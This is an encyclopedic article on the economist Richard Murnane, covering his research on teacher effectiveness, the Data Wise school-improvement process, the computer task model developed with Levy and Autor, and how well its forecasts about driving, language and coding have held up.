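# Richard Murnane: career and research of an economist of education, computers and skills

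## Who is Richard Murnane, and how did he become an economist of education?

Richard J. Murnane (born 1945) is an American economist who studies schools, teachers and the labour market that pupils later enter. He joined the faculty of the Harvard Graduate School of Education in 1983 and is now its Thompson Research Professor. Economists of education such as Murnane use the methods of economics to study what raises learning, what it costs and what it is worth in later earnings. He has also spent a good part of his career studying how computers change the skills that employers want.

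Murnane has retired from teaching but continues his research, according to the Harvard Graduate School of Education's profile *At the Nexus of Education and Economy*. His *Curriculum Vita* (2025) lists a 2024 article on whether community-college students increasingly choose high-paying fields and another, forthcoming in June 2025, on a science test that Massachusetts teenagers had to pass to graduate from high school. He does much of this work as a senior member of a research team at Brown University's Annenberg Institute. The team is studying how far Massachusetts community colleges give students skills and credentials that employers will pay for, according to the National Academy of Education's *Richard Murnane*.

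Murnane is also a research associate of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private non-profit organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that circulates economists' working papers and holds meetings for their authors. Research associate is the NBER's senior rank of affiliation, although the same title means a junior post at most universities. Those who hold it are normally tenured professors employed elsewhere. Murnane already had the title in May 2013, when the Harvard Graduate School of Education published *Murnane Named Acting Dean* (2013).

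### Teachers' son, reluctant conscript, mathematics teacher

Both of Murnane's parents were teachers. His father became a high-school principal, first in Newburyport, Massachusetts, and then in Danbury, Connecticut, where Murnane attended his father's school. In an October 2025 interview with the labour economist Orley Ashenfelter for *The Work Goes On*, an oral-history podcast of Princeton University's Industrial Relations Section, Murnane traced his choice of subject to stories about schools that he had heard at the supper table since early childhood. The most important was about his father, an immigrant's son with very little money, who had not expected to go to college but got a last-minute chance to attend the University of New Hampshire, which changed his life. Murnane wanted to investigate the idea that education could move a person up in the world.

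Murnane took a degree in economics at Williams College in Massachusetts in 1966 and spent a Fulbright year at the University of Kiel in Germany. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) both accepted him for graduate study, and Robert Solow, the MIT growth theorist, sent him an encouraging note. He chose Yale because his favourite Williams teacher, an economic historian named Bill Gates (not the Microsoft founder), had recently been there and thought well of it. He received a master's degree from Yale in 1968.

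Then the army drafted Murnane. During his year in Kiel, the European press coverage of the Vietnam War had horrified him. He would not go to Canada and had decided to accept jail if necessary. A colleague in economics talked him out of it and mentioned a friend who ran a Jesuit high school in Houston and might need a mathematics teacher. Murnane taught there from 1968 to 1971, and the job kept him out of the war.

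By his own account, Murnane wasn't a very good teacher, because he didn't know how to teach. But he noticed that how well he taught depended a great deal on which students were in the class, and that one or two disturbed children could take up much of the time for instruction. He later wrote about this as an economist. About forty years ago, he asked a teacher whether having two fewer children in her class would make her more effective, and she asked whether she could choose the two.

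When Murnane returned to Yale at 26, the university had little to offer in labour economics. Murnane recalls that many students wanted the subject to be Marxist economics, but he did not. Richard Nelson, an economist best known for his work on how industries discover and spread new techniques, became what Murnane calls "a guiding force" and remained a close friend for fifty years. Murnane also worked with Guy Orcutt, who built microsimulation models, which use a computer to trace a policy's effects on individual households.

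Nelson's influence is easy to see in Murnane's later work. In 1984 he and Murnane published *Production and Innovation When Techniques Are Tacit*, which used education as its case. A tacit technique is one that practitioners can carry out but cannot fully write down, so a successful school cannot simply give another school a manual of its methods. In 2003 Murnane, Levy and Autor built their account of computers around a closely related idea, nonroutine tasks, which are tasks whose rules people cannot state well enough to program.

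### The New Haven study

Murnane wrote his dissertation when many people believed that schools made little difference after accounting for children's family backgrounds. They drew this conclusion from a huge federal survey that the sociologist James Coleman and his colleagues had published in 1966. But Coleman's team had only school-wide averages for teachers, so they could not link individual children to the teachers who had taught them.

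Eric Hanushek, another young economist, made that connection in a 1971 article in the *American Economic Review* on teacher characteristics and gains in achievement. His approach stood out because he used "micro data", records of individual pupils and their own teachers, and measured how much the pupils' scores had risen. Well-prepared pupils will end the year with high scores almost regardless of how they are taught, so final scores alone are a poor measure of teaching. Murnane had just read Hanushek when he got a chance to collect data in New Haven, where Yale is located. He decided to do what he described to Ashenfelter as "kind of a replication", with richer data.

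To get the data, Murnane went down to the basement of a school where the paper files were kept and spent months copying out by hand who the children were, who had taught them and how they had scored on tests. Ashenfelter remarked in the interview that sociologists did this sort of work in the early 1970s but economists hardly ever did. Electronic school records became common enough to spare researchers this work only in the 1990s.

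With such records in hand, a researcher can estimate an equation. In its simplest form, for studies of this family, it reads:

A₁ = λA₀ + βF + T + e

Here A₁ is a child's test score at the end of the year, A₀ is the child's score at the start, F is family background, and T is the teacher's contribution. The researcher estimates the weights λ and β from the data, and e is the part of the final score that the other terms don't explain. If T differs a lot between classrooms for children with similar starting scores and family backgrounds, then it matters who teaches them.

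Murnane's dissertation on New Haven, *The Impact of School Resources on the Learning of Inner-City Children* (1974), led him to three findings that he still picks out half a century later. Teachers differed enormously in effectiveness, they got much better during their first two or three years on the job, and the education of a child's parents also made a big difference. He told Ashenfelter that the first and last findings weren't much of a surprise. Even so, the first answered the gloomy reading of Coleman, and thirty years later economists still cited the New Haven work, alongside Hanushek's, as early evidence that teachers differ in effectiveness.

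Murnane, a former mathematics teacher, was well placed to see a weakness in an equation like this. If the researcher observes each teacher with only one class, T also includes the effect of anything unusual about that class, such as a disruptive student. Separating the teacher's effect from the class's requires records of the same teacher over several years.

The finding about experience also needs care because pupils of fifth-year teachers could learn more than pupils of beginners for several reasons. The more experienced teachers may have improved with practice, the district may have hired from a stronger pool of applicants five years earlier, or the weaker teachers from that earlier group may have quit, raising the average without anyone having improved. Murnane and Barbara Phillips examined this problem in a 1981 article, *Learning by Doing, Vintage, and Selection*, whose title names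 the three possibilities in that order. If practice explains the difference, a district gains by keeping its new teachers past the first few years, but if selection explains it, the district gains by being choosier.

Murnane's New Haven work showed that teachers differ, but not which ones a principal should hire. In a companion paper, *What Do Effective Teachers of Inner-City Children have in Common?*, Murnane and Phillips (1981) examined how far teachers' classroom behaviour, and how far their background and training, could account for differences in the vocabulary gains of black children in four elementary grades. This matters for pay because a salary scale can reward only what an administrator can see on paper, and it rewards the wrong things if those don't predict learning.

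In New Haven, Murnane also talked to the principals of the schools in his sample, which was unusual for an economist. He credits them with helping him understand his computer results. He kept doing this kind of firsthand research, and years later he stood in a bank through the night watching clerks deal with bad cheques.

John Quigley, an economist Murnane worked with at Yale, put him in touch with a publisher, and the dissertation became a 125-page book, *The impact of school resources on the learning of inner city children* (1975). Murnane now regards this as "a huge mistake" for his early career. He had not realised that he could publish the book and also turn parts of it into articles for economics journals, which economics departments look at when they decide whom to promote. After a review essay in 1975, his publication list has no article until 1979. The book did get some notice, including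 a review by Rebecca Maynard (1977) in the *Journal of Human Resources*. Two years later she and Murnane published a paper in the same journal on whether a guaranteed minimum income for families improved children's performance at school.

### Two economics departments and a school of education

Murnane's first academic job, from 1974 to 1978, was in the economics department of the University of Pennsylvania. He thought the department was great but a poor fit for him. Around 1975 he asked the chairman whether he could teach a course on the economics of education. The chairman refused, but said he could teach labour economics and include a little education in it. Ashenfelter, also an economist at the time, remembers colleagues wondering why anyone would study the economics of education when there was unemployment in the world.

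In 1978 Murnane returned to Yale to join its economics department, which suited him better, though still not perfectly. He was working on the labour market for teachers, particularly why it could make sense for a union contract to reward seniority and why merit pay kept failing to last. He says he had a lot of trouble interesting economics journals in either question and would give up and send the papers to policy or education journals, which accepted them readily, though publishing there did little for his standing as an economist.

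His publication list mostly matches his memory. The seniority paper came out in the *American Journal of Education* in 1981, and the best-known merit-pay paper in the *Harvard Educational Review* in 1986. But he also published in an economics journal, the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, in 1981 and again in 1984, the second time on how teachers enter and leave the profession. The resistance seems to have been more to questions that depended on how schools work internally than to education as a subject.

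Harvard's school of education hired him as an associate professor in 1983 and promoted him to full professor in 1987. His new colleagues knew about child development and about what goes on between a teacher and a class. Harvard's labour economists, first Richard Freeman and then Lawrence Katz, and the NBER welcomed him too, so he could study schools and remain an economist, as he had wanted. He calls the arrangement "a real joy".

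In 1997 he became the Juliana W. and William Foss Thompson Professor of Education and Society. He was academic dean of the school in 2005–06 and became acting dean on 1 July 2013, after Kathleen McCartney left to become president of Smith College. He was already helping to search for her permanent successor, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard education school interim dean Richard Murnane*. He has held his present research professorship since 2013.

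### Boston and Data Wise

In 2001 Murnane began a year as special senior assistant to the superintendent of the Boston Public Schools. His task was to help schools use pupils' test results to improve teaching. Schools were receiving more and more of these results, but teachers needed more than scores to decide what to do in class.

This led Murnane and two Harvard colleagues, Kathryn Boudett and Elizabeth City, to develop the Data Wise Improvement Process, which they set out in the 2005 book *Data Wise*. The process has eight steps in three phases. To prepare, a school's staff form teams and learn what they can and cannot conclude from test scores. To inquire, they summarise the results, study pupils' work to find a specific difficulty, and examine their own lessons for a cause. To act, they agree on a change in teaching, decide how they will judge whether it worked, and then carry it out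 and check.

If the scores showed that children do badly on word problems, a team of teachers following the process would read the children's answers before deciding whether to buy a new workbook. They might find that most of the children could do the arithmetic but got confused when a problem had two steps. The teachers would then watch one another teach such problems, and perhaps discover that they had all been doing the second step for the class.

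Data Wise began in one city's schools and has since grown into a long-term project with courses, further books and teaching materials. By the Harvard Graduate School of Education's count, these have reached nearly 180,000 educators. That count doesn't measure whether children in Data Wise schools learn more.

Murnane had found large differences between individual teachers, yet he put his effort into getting them to work in teams. He explained why in *Educational Policy Research* (2009), an invited lecture to an association of policy researchers. Two results had puzzled him. First, Teach for America places academically strong college graduates in schools with many poor children, yet on average they were not much better than other teachers, if they were better at all. Murnane taught more than a dozen of its alumni every year and could hardly imagine abler recruits. Second, researchers at RAND,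 a policy research institute, had found that the same teacher's measured effect varied considerably from year to year, and that these changes made up about half of all the variation that was not noise. He concluded that a good school had to be more than a collection of good teachers.

He suggested that the swings came from disruptive children, whom he had met in Houston, and from inconsistent teaching methods. A struggling pupil who learned to multiply fractions one way last year gets lost when taught a different method this year. No teacher can fix either problem alone. He also pointed to a 2009 study by Kirabo Jackson and Elias Bruegmann, who found that teachers' success depended on how effective their colleagues were, especially for beginners. This might explain why talented recruits had struggled in schools with weak staffs.

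Murnane instead took his model from medicine. The surgeon Atul Gawande had written that the 117 American centres treating cystic fibrosis, an inherited lung disease, all quickly adopted any treatment that trials had shown to work, yet their patients' survival differed widely. A centre in Minneapolis consistently ranked first. Its staff met every week to review every patient's care, responded aggressively to the first sign of trouble, and all practised in the same way. Murnane wanted schools to be "learning organizations" of this kind, and the Data Wise routine of shared evidence and mutual observation seems to be an attempt to build them.

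Murnane himself raised the difficulty that most statistical studies find large differences between teachers and little or no difference between schools, which is hardly what one would expect if working together mattered so much. He replied that most schools are not learning organisations, so there is little for the studies to detect. He may well be right, but then the same studies cannot support his view either. Testing it requires comparing schools that do work as learning organisations with similar schools that don't.

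### Honours and collaborators

Murnane's first honors came from the field of education. The National Academy of Education, which elects members for outstanding scholarship on education, chose him in 1990. Harvard's school of education gave him its Morningstar Family Teaching Award in 2007 for his work as a teacher and mentor. In 2010 he became a fellow of the American Educational Research Association, the main professional body in the field, which reserves the rank for researchers of exceptional achievement. In 2013 the Society of Labor Economists made him a fellow, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society that elects leading people from every discipline, made him a member. The academy's member page, *Richard J. Murnane*, lists his specialty as "Psychological Sciences", although he is an economist, and credits him with more than a hundred peer-reviewed articles.

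Murnane wrote few of his important works alone. His longest-running co-author is John Willett, a statistician at Harvard's school of education. They published joint papers from 1987 to 2024 and wrote a textbook on research methods that grew out of a course they taught together. Murnane also worked with Greg Duncan, an economist at the University of California, Irvine, on how growing inequality in family incomes affects the schooling of poor children.

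Frank Levy, an economist at MIT, began publishing with Murnane in the early 1990s, and they wrote two books together on the skills that a changing economy rewards. David Autor, a labour economist also at MIT, wrote four publications with them between 2002 and 2004. One of these, a 2003 article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, introduced the task model. In this model, cheaper computers replace labour in routine tasks, which a machine can do by following explicit programmed rules, and raise the value of the nonroutine tasks that remain.

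## What did Murnane, Levy and Autor find about computers and skills?

After the 1970s, the pay of American workers with college degrees rose relative to that of other workers. Over the same years, the industries and plants that bought the most computers also came to employ more graduates. Many economists attributed this to skill-biased technical change, which is technical change that raises employers' demand for educated workers relative to others. But that term mostly renames the pattern, and Murnane and his co-authors tried to find out what a computer does in an office that makes a graduate worth more there.

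### What employers paid for

Murnane, Willett and Levy (1995), in *The Growing Importance of Cognitive Skills in Wage Determination*, looked at skills directly instead of counting years of schooling. They used two national surveys that followed high-school seniors for six years, one for the class of 1972 and one for the class of 1980. Both classes took the same test of basic mathematics (fractions, decimals, line graphs), so their scores were comparable. The researchers compared these scores with hourly wages at age 24.

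Among men who went straight to work after graduating from high school in 1972, those who had mastered this mathematics earned 48 cents an hour more than those who were weak at it. For the class of 1980, the gap was $1.14. For women, it grew from 78 cents to $1.48, according to the Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Growing Importance of Cognitive Skills in Wage Determination* (1995), with all figures in 1988 dollars. Among women, the growing reward for skills also accounted for the whole increase in the wage premium for education beyond high school. So at least part of the apparent rise in the reward for going to college was a rise in the reward for skills that college students already had at 18.

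Men's mathematics scores made no difference to their wages at age 20 and mattered only later, perhaps because employers need time to find out what a new worker can do. Levy pointed out that this leaves schools with the awkward task of persuading teenagers to learn mathematics that may not raise their pay in their first job.

Test scores generally account for little more than 10 to 20 percent of the variation in earnings, according to the National Academies. Several later studies concluded that the return to cognitive skills fell for young workers who came after these two classes, so the increase may have been specific to that period.

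Murnane and Levy built their first book, *Teaching the New Basic Skills* (1996), on this research. To get a middle-class job, they wrote, a young person needed to be able to read and do mathematics at ninth-grade level or better, solve problems by forming and testing hypotheses, work in groups with people of different backgrounds, speak and write clearly, and use a personal computer for simple tasks such as word processing.

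The item about groups came partly from visits to employers. Honda's plant in Marysville, Ohio, paid high wages when high-school graduates were doing badly, so it could be very choosy. Murnane described its hiring method in an interview with Princeton University's Industrial Relations Section. Honda began with cheap checks, such as drug tests and employment history. Candidates who passed then did a task that nobody could do alone, such as putting up a tent, while trained observers watched how well they included people unlike themselves. Honda was willing to spend a lot on this last step, which suggests that it valued the skill and couldn't judge it from an application form.

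### Two floors of a bank

A wage survey can show that employers pay more for a skill, but not how computers affect this, so the economists needed to compare a workplace before and after computers were introduced. In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) studied two back-office departments of one of the twenty largest American banks, which they called Cabot Bank. They conducted 25 interviews with clerks, supervisors and managers over fifteen months and watched about ten hours of work in each department. In 1994 the bank had introduced cameras that photographed every cheque and software that read the amounts from the pictures.

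Downstairs, the bank processed ordinary deposits. A single "proof machine operator" used to remove the staples from a bundle of cheques, type in the amounts, add them up and look for the mistake if the total didn't match the deposit slip. The software took over much of the typing, though by 1999 it could still read only about 57 percent of the amounts. Managers followed the equipment vendor's recommendation and split the remaining work into three narrow jobs. *Upstairs Downstairs* (2002), a shorter account that Autor, Levy and Murnane wrote for a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, gives the pay for each in 1998 dollars. Preparers, who removed staples and turned the cheques the right way round, earned $9.51 an hour, compared with $10.03 for the old operators. Image balancers, who traced errors on a screen, earned $11. Keyers typed in the amounts the software couldn't read, and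 the fastest made $13.50 with bonuses. The department now needed 53 workers per million cheques instead of 67, but the bank was growing fast enough that it laid nobody off.

Upstairs, clerks dealt with the roughly 3 percent of cheques that had problems. Each clerk handled one kind of problem. A customer short of cash might write several cheques and then try to stop them. Three clerks would then each look for the same piece of paper, so the bank sometimes charged the customer two fees by mistake. One manager said, "People checked their brains at the door," and turnover was 30 percent a year.

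The vice president in charge wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs", and asked the clerks what irritated them. They wanted to divide the work by customer, so that one person would handle every problem on an account. The bank agreed and gave each clerk 80 hours of training. It started the new arrangement before the imaging system was ready, and to the managers' surprise the staff needed for the same 65,000 exceptions a day dropped at once from 650 to 530. By 1998, with imaging, the department had 470 workers. Their hourly pay had risen from $10.64 to $13.50, and the bank had begun to recruit more college graduates. Murnane told Ashenfelter that the computer skills hadn't been hard to teach, but that it had been hard to teach how the whole system fitted together.

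The same technology produced narrower jobs on the first floor of the building and broader ones on the second. The American Prospect (2003) presented the case as an example of managers' discretion. That is fair, but the two floors also had different work to organise. It helps if one person sees both a customer's overdraft and their stop-payment order, because they are parts of the same problem, whereas pulling out staples has little to do with finding an arithmetical error. The fall from 650 to 530 also shows why computers shouldn't be credited with every change that happens around the time they arrive, since the bank could have made that one years earlier.

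### The task model

On both floors, the computer had taken over the work that programmers could write down as rules, and people did the rest. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) turned this observation into a model of the whole economy. They treated a job as a bundle of tasks because a computer seldom replaces a whole job. Cash machines, for example, took over much of the bank teller's work but couldn't check a signature or make conversation.

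Murnane, Levy and Autor divided work tasks into four kinds. Record-keeping is a routine cognitive task and repetitive assembly is a routine manual one. Computers substitute for workers in both. Medical diagnosis and persuading a customer are nonroutine cognitive tasks, where computers complement workers by making their remaining work more productive. Cleaning a building is a nonroutine manual task. The economists expected computers to make little difference to this kind either way, and left it out of their equations.

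The model rests on three assumptions:

- Computers can replace people more easily in routine tasks than in nonroutine ones.
- Routine and nonroutine tasks are imperfect substitutes for each other, so a law firm that is short of lawyers can't make up for it with more filing.
- More routine input makes nonroutine work more productive, as a thorough search of past cases improves a lawyer's argument.

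A single production function captures all three:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) · L_N^β

Q is the economy's output, which sells at a price of 1. L_R is the amount of routine labour, L_N is the amount of nonroutine labour, and C is computer capital, measured by the routine work it can do. The exponent β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of nonroutine work in production. L_R and C are added together because a unit of either does the same work. Employers will therefore pay no more for a unit of routine labour than ρ, the price of the computer capital that could replace it, so the routine wage is also ρ. The model's other results follow from the fall in ρ as computers get cheaper.

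In a competitive market, each input earns what one more unit of it adds to output. If β is 0.5 and θ is the amount of routine input, human and computer together, per unit of nonroutine labour, the routine wage is 0.5/√θ and the nonroutine wage is 0.5√θ. When ρ, the price of computer capital, is 0.5, θ is 1 and both wages are 0.5. If ρ halves to 0.25, the routine wage also falls to 0.25. Firms buy computers until θ reaches 4, and the nonroutine wage rises to 1. Nobody has become better at nonroutine work, but each person doing it has four times as much routine input to work with. The ratio of the nonroutine to the routine wage rises from 1 to 4.

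Workers in the model differ in how good they are at routine and nonroutine tasks, and they choose whichever pays them more. Before the price fell, a worker who could supply one unit of routine work or half a unit of nonroutine work earned 0.5 in a routine job and would have earned 0.25 in a nonroutine one. Afterwards she would earn 0.25 in the routine job and 0.5 in the nonroutine one, so she switches and her pay stays the same. A worker who can supply only a tenth of a unit of nonroutine work stays in his routine job and loses half his income. Educated workers tend to be relatively good at nonroutine tasks, so in the model cheaper computers raise the relative demand for graduates.

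### Testing it on four decades of jobs

To test the model, the economists needed to know what people did at work, which few surveys had covered. They used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a handbook that the US Department of Labor had compiled to help employment offices place job seekers. Its examiners had visited workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 scales. Autor, Levy and Murnane picked five of these scales and joined them to census and survey records of who held which job from 1960 to 1998. They ranked the scores against the 1960 workforce, so each scale averaged 50 in that year.

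| Kind of task | Scale in the *Dictionary* | Change in average rank, 1970–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | Mathematical reasoning | +6.8 |
| Nonroutine interactive | Directing, controlling and planning | +11.5 |
| Routine cognitive | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | −8.7 |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | −4.3 |
| Nonroutine manual | Coordination of eye, hand and foot | −4.9 |

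Murnane, Levy and Autor's main finding was that routine work, which had still been increasing in the 1960s, declined from the 1970s, while nonroutine cognitive work grew. These changes were concentrated in the industries that adopted computers fastest. Those industries had shown no significant shift of this kind in the 1960s, which makes it less likely that they were already changing for some other reason.

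The economists then checked whether employers had simply hired more college graduates, who do more nonroutine work. But tasks had also shifted among workers with the same education. The spread of computers could account for the entire shift among high-school graduates and people with some college. For high-school dropouts and college graduates, the estimates were in the same direction but weren't statistically significant.

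Finally, the work within occupations changed. In 1976 a government careers handbook described secretaries as people who typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. By 2000 the same handbook described them as training new staff and doing research on the internet. When the Department of Labor's examiners rated occupations again for the 1991 edition of the *Dictionary*, those where computer use had grown most had lost more routine cognitive work and gained more nonroutine cognitive work. Routine manual work showed no such pattern.

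This evidence has weak points. Finger dexterity is a crude measure of routine manual work, since a surgeon needs it too. When Autor and colleagues replaced their five scales with broader composites, the results mostly held, but the link between computers and declining routine cognitive work was significant only in the 1990s. The composite for interactive work also showed a significant link in the 1960s, before computers could have had much effect. The researchers acknowledged that the choice of scales mattered.

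### How much of the demand for graduates?

The model can explain 60 percent of the shift in demand towards college-educated labour from 1970 to 1998, the article's best-known figure. The economists first estimated how closely each kind of task was associated with the employment of graduates. They used these estimates to convert the task changes predicted from computerization into extra demand for graduates, then compared the result with the total growth in demand implied by wages and employment.

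The detailed calculations support the 60 percent figure for 1980 to 1998, a shorter period than the abstract gives. In those years, relative demand for college labour grew by 3.81 log points a year (roughly 3.8 percent), and task changes linked to computers account for 2.29 of those points. For the whole period from 1970, the figure is 20 to 25 percent, and it counts only movements of workers between occupations, because the examiners' second round of ratings can't be applied that far back.

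In the working-paper version, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2001) put the share for 1970 to 1998 at 30 to 40 percent. They don't explain the increase to 60 percent in the published article, though they note that the earlier version used the *Dictionary*'s raw scores instead of ranks, with qualitatively identical results. The change of period may well matter more. They called the exercise "illustrative" because it treats computers as the cause of task changes, when firms decide on both together. The calculation is best read as showing that the effect could be large, not as a measurement of its size.

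### The New Division of Labor

In 2004 Murnane and Levy published *The New Division of Labor*, which presented the argument to general readers. They described nonroutine cognitive work in plainer terms, as expert thinking and complex communication. Expert thinking is solving problems for which there are no rules, such as diagnosing a car fault that the manual doesn't cover. Complex communication is conveying a particular interpretation of information, as a teacher or negotiator does.

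The book also connected computers with the movement of jobs overseas, then a heated subject in American politics. If a job can be written down as rules, a computer may be able to do it, and so may a worker in another country, with little risk of misunderstanding. Murnane and Levy gave examples in an interview with Greer Bautz (2004), also titled *The New Division of Labor*. Workers in India were reading the moderately complicated scripts of American call centres, while speech-recognition software already handled the simplest ones. Airline kiosks issued boarding passes because the transaction requires only a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the passenger has a reservation.

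Murnane and Levy argued that computers would change the mix of jobs but not the number. Agriculture had employed half of American workers in 1880 and later employed only about 3 percent, but people moved into jobs that hadn't existed before. They expected most job growth at the top of the range and the largest relative losses in the lower middle, in clerical and assembly-line work that high-school graduates typically did. They called this a hollowing-out. They wanted schools to teach expert thinking and complex communication through the existing subjects, since pupils can practise both in a history lesson and still need to learn reading and mathematics first.

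### Do computers explain wage inequality?

David Card and John DiNardo, two labour economists, had already criticised the wider case for skill-biased technical change in 2002. Their main objection was that wage inequality jumped in the early 1980s and then levelled off in the 1990s, even though computers were then spreading and improving faster than ever. The jump coincided with a fall in the real value of the minimum wage, which they thought explained much of it better. They also pointed out that computers don't obviously explain why women's pay rose relative to men's in the same period, or why the premium for a degree rose so much more for young workers than for older ones.

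This objection also applies to the task model, because the effects on tasks it describes were largest in the 1990s. Autor, Lawrence Katz and Melissa Kearney replied in 2008 that the gap between middling and low earners had widened in the early 1980s and then stopped, but the gap between high and middling earners had kept growing steadily. The minimum wage can't explain that growth, since few people above the middle earn close to it. The hollowing-out may explain why the two gaps behaved differently, because computers took over routine work in the middle but had little effect on low-paid cleaners and waiters. They also argued that the premium for a degree depends on the supply of graduates, which had begun to grow more slowly just when the premium took off. They conceded that growth in demand for graduates seemed to slow in the 1990s, which remained a puzzle.

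Lawrence Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt renewed the criticism in 2013, this time of the task account itself. They argued that middle-wage occupations had been losing ground since the 1950s, long before inequality rose, so their decline could hardly have caused it. In the 2000s, employment grew mainly in low-wage occupations, not in high-wage ones, yet the gap between high earners and other workers kept widening. They also found that most of the growth in inequality was between people in the same occupation. They blamed policy instead, including weaker unions and a lower minimum wage.

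The 2003 article partly answers the point about occupations. About 40 percent of the computer effect it estimated after 1980 came from changes within occupations, so the pay of two secretaries could diverge if one did research and the other still typed. But the article measured average tasks in each occupation and didn't link them to the pay of individual secretaries, so it can't show that this happened. The point about the 2000s is harder to answer, because demand for cognitive tasks seems to have weakened from about 2000 while inequality persisted. The evidence that computers changed what people do at work is much stronger than the evidence that they account for most of the growth in wage inequality.

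## How well has their account of what computers cannot do held up?

The task model depends on separating work that a computer can do from work that it can't. In 2003, Autor and colleagues based this distinction on whether people can put the rules for the work into words. They quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "We can know more than we can tell" and gave the example of driving, a skill that no amount of theory about motor cars can replace. A programmer can't write a driver's rules into software if the driver can't state them. The economists therefore counted driving through city traffic as nonroutine, along with reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque. They added that very few computer systems could solve novel problems or form persuasive arguments.

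They qualified these claims carefully, writing that tasks demanding flexibility and creativity did "not (yet)" lend themselves to computers. In a footnote they mentioned neural networks, which learn patterns from examples instead of following written instructions, but thought these had played little part in the computer revolution so far. Their account of cheques was already slightly out of date. Yann LeCun and colleagues had reported in 1998 that their neural network was reading several million cheques a day, though nobody had written rules for recognising the digits.

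Murnane and Levy were firmer when they addressed general readers. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004) they considered a left turn against oncoming traffic and wrote that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that could replicate what the driver does. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne later quoted the sentence in *The Future of Employment*. Murnane and Levy told Bautz that computers "cannot replicate" expert thinking and complex communication, and that nobody could automate the work of carpenters and plumbers, who constantly face new problems.

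They made their boldest forecast in the book's first chapter. They expected the line between human and computer work to shift as computer scientists made progress, but wrote that it "continues to move in the same direction", so that well-paid human work would consist more and more of expert thinking and complex communication. That forecast could turn out wrong even if every item on their list of what computers could not do was right in 2004.

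### *Dancing with Robots*

Levy and Murnane (2013) restated the argument in *Dancing with Robots*, a report for the think tank Third Way, when phones had begun to answer questions. They wrote that a computer can take over a task if the task meets two conditions. Under the information condition, people must be able to identify all the information the task requires and supply it in a form a computer can process. Under the processing condition, they must be able to express the processing in rules.

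They now allowed for rules that nobody writes down. A deductive rule is a step of logic, like the airline kiosk's yes-or-no questions. An inductive rule is an equation that statisticians estimate from past cases. Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, used old loans to estimate how much weight to give a borrower's credit history, savings and property when predicting default. Mortgage brokers then applied the equation to new borrowers.

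Siri, the iPhone's assistant, relied on inductive rules and showed how far they had advanced. When asked whether a dog could jump over a house, it listed nearby kennels, having recognised the words but not the meaning. Levy and Murnane attributed this to a lack of common sense, the thousands of facts that are too obvious to mention. In their driving example, a softball rolls into the street and a collision-avoidance laser detects an object three and a half inches wide, which seems harmless. An experienced driver brakes because a child may be running after it. The computer fails the information condition because the laser cannot supply what the driver remembers about children and balls.

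Problems that nobody has foreseen don't meet the processing condition. One car's air conditioning blew warm only when the car stopped at a light, and every standard test came back normal. Someone repairing the car after a collision had swapped two wires, so the radiator fan ran backwards and blew hot air over the condenser. To find this, a mechanic had to recognise that the usual procedure wasn't working and try something else. Levy and Murnane thought this ability would be hard to computerize.

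They expected three kinds of work to remain for people: solving unstructured problems, working with new information (making sense of it and explaining it to others), and nonroutine manual tasks, in which they included driving a truck safely. They thought these would provide plenty of jobs. A committee of eminent scientists and writers had warned President Johnson in 1964 that computers would soon cause mass unemployment, but the American economy had since added 74 million jobs.

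They thought the real challenge was to educate many more young people for the jobs computers couldn't do. After Ford began replacing carburettors with computer-controlled fuel injection in the late 1970s, half the mechanics who took its training course failed, many because they couldn't read the manuals well enough. In 2011 only about a third of American eighth-graders were proficient readers.

### The left turn

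Critics have quoted the left-turn example more than anything else in the book. Fortune's *Humans are underrated* (2015) presented it as a claim that a computer would find it extremely difficult "ever" to drive, and said Google's autonomous car had refuted it six years after the book came out. That is a bit unfair, because Levy and Murnane had written about discovering rules that replicate a driver's behavior, and Google's early cars had a human driver for emergencies and hand-edited maps of the few roads they used.

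Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. By April 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the cars' crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. The cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, which is where most left turns happen.

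So the forecast was wrong, although it took sixteen years, not six, before the public could hail a driverless car. The reasoning behind it held up better, because engineers never found a complete set of rules for driving. They trained much of the system on examples and kept some of the aids that Levy and Murnane had noticed. Waymo's cars still use detailed maps and can send a request for advice to a person in a remote office.

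Research models show how hard it is to learn to drive. The simulation study *LaWanle* (2026) tested such models, not taxis in service, and found that almost all those it tested on red lights ran between 32 and 59 percent of the ones they met. One model, DrivoR, made a necessary lane change before a junction cleanly in only 2 of 32 attempts.

In 2013, Frank Levy and Murnane counted truck driving as human work, but five years later, in *Computers and populism*, Levy (2018) projected that autonomous long-distance trucks would be developed in the near term.

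### Words, code and new problems

Language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text, have made most of what Levy and Murnane wrote about language out of date. Any current chatbot can explain that a dog can't jump over a house. The models learned the common sense that the two economists thought too obvious to notice, because people write about balls, streets and children together often enough.

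Computers can now also persuade people, at least in text. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When the model had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive in 64 percent of the cases where one side did better. Without those facts, it did about as well as a person. The experiment doesn't cover everything Murnane and Levy meant by complex communication, since the good salesperson in their example also reads the customer's face and tone of voice. But they had thought even the arguing would be very hard to express in rules.

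In 2004 Murnane and Levy told Bautz that basic coding was moving overseas because it was codified work, which programmers everywhere learned from the same textbooks. By their logic computers should have been able to do it too, but for nearly twenty years they mostly couldn't. That changed quickly. On SWE-bench, a test made of real faults in open-source programs, the best language model fixed about 2 percent of the faults in 2023, and by late 2025 the best fixed about 80 percent of a checked subset. Finding a fault in unfamiliar code is much like finding the swapped wires, because the programmer has to form a hypothesis, test it and drop it if it fails.

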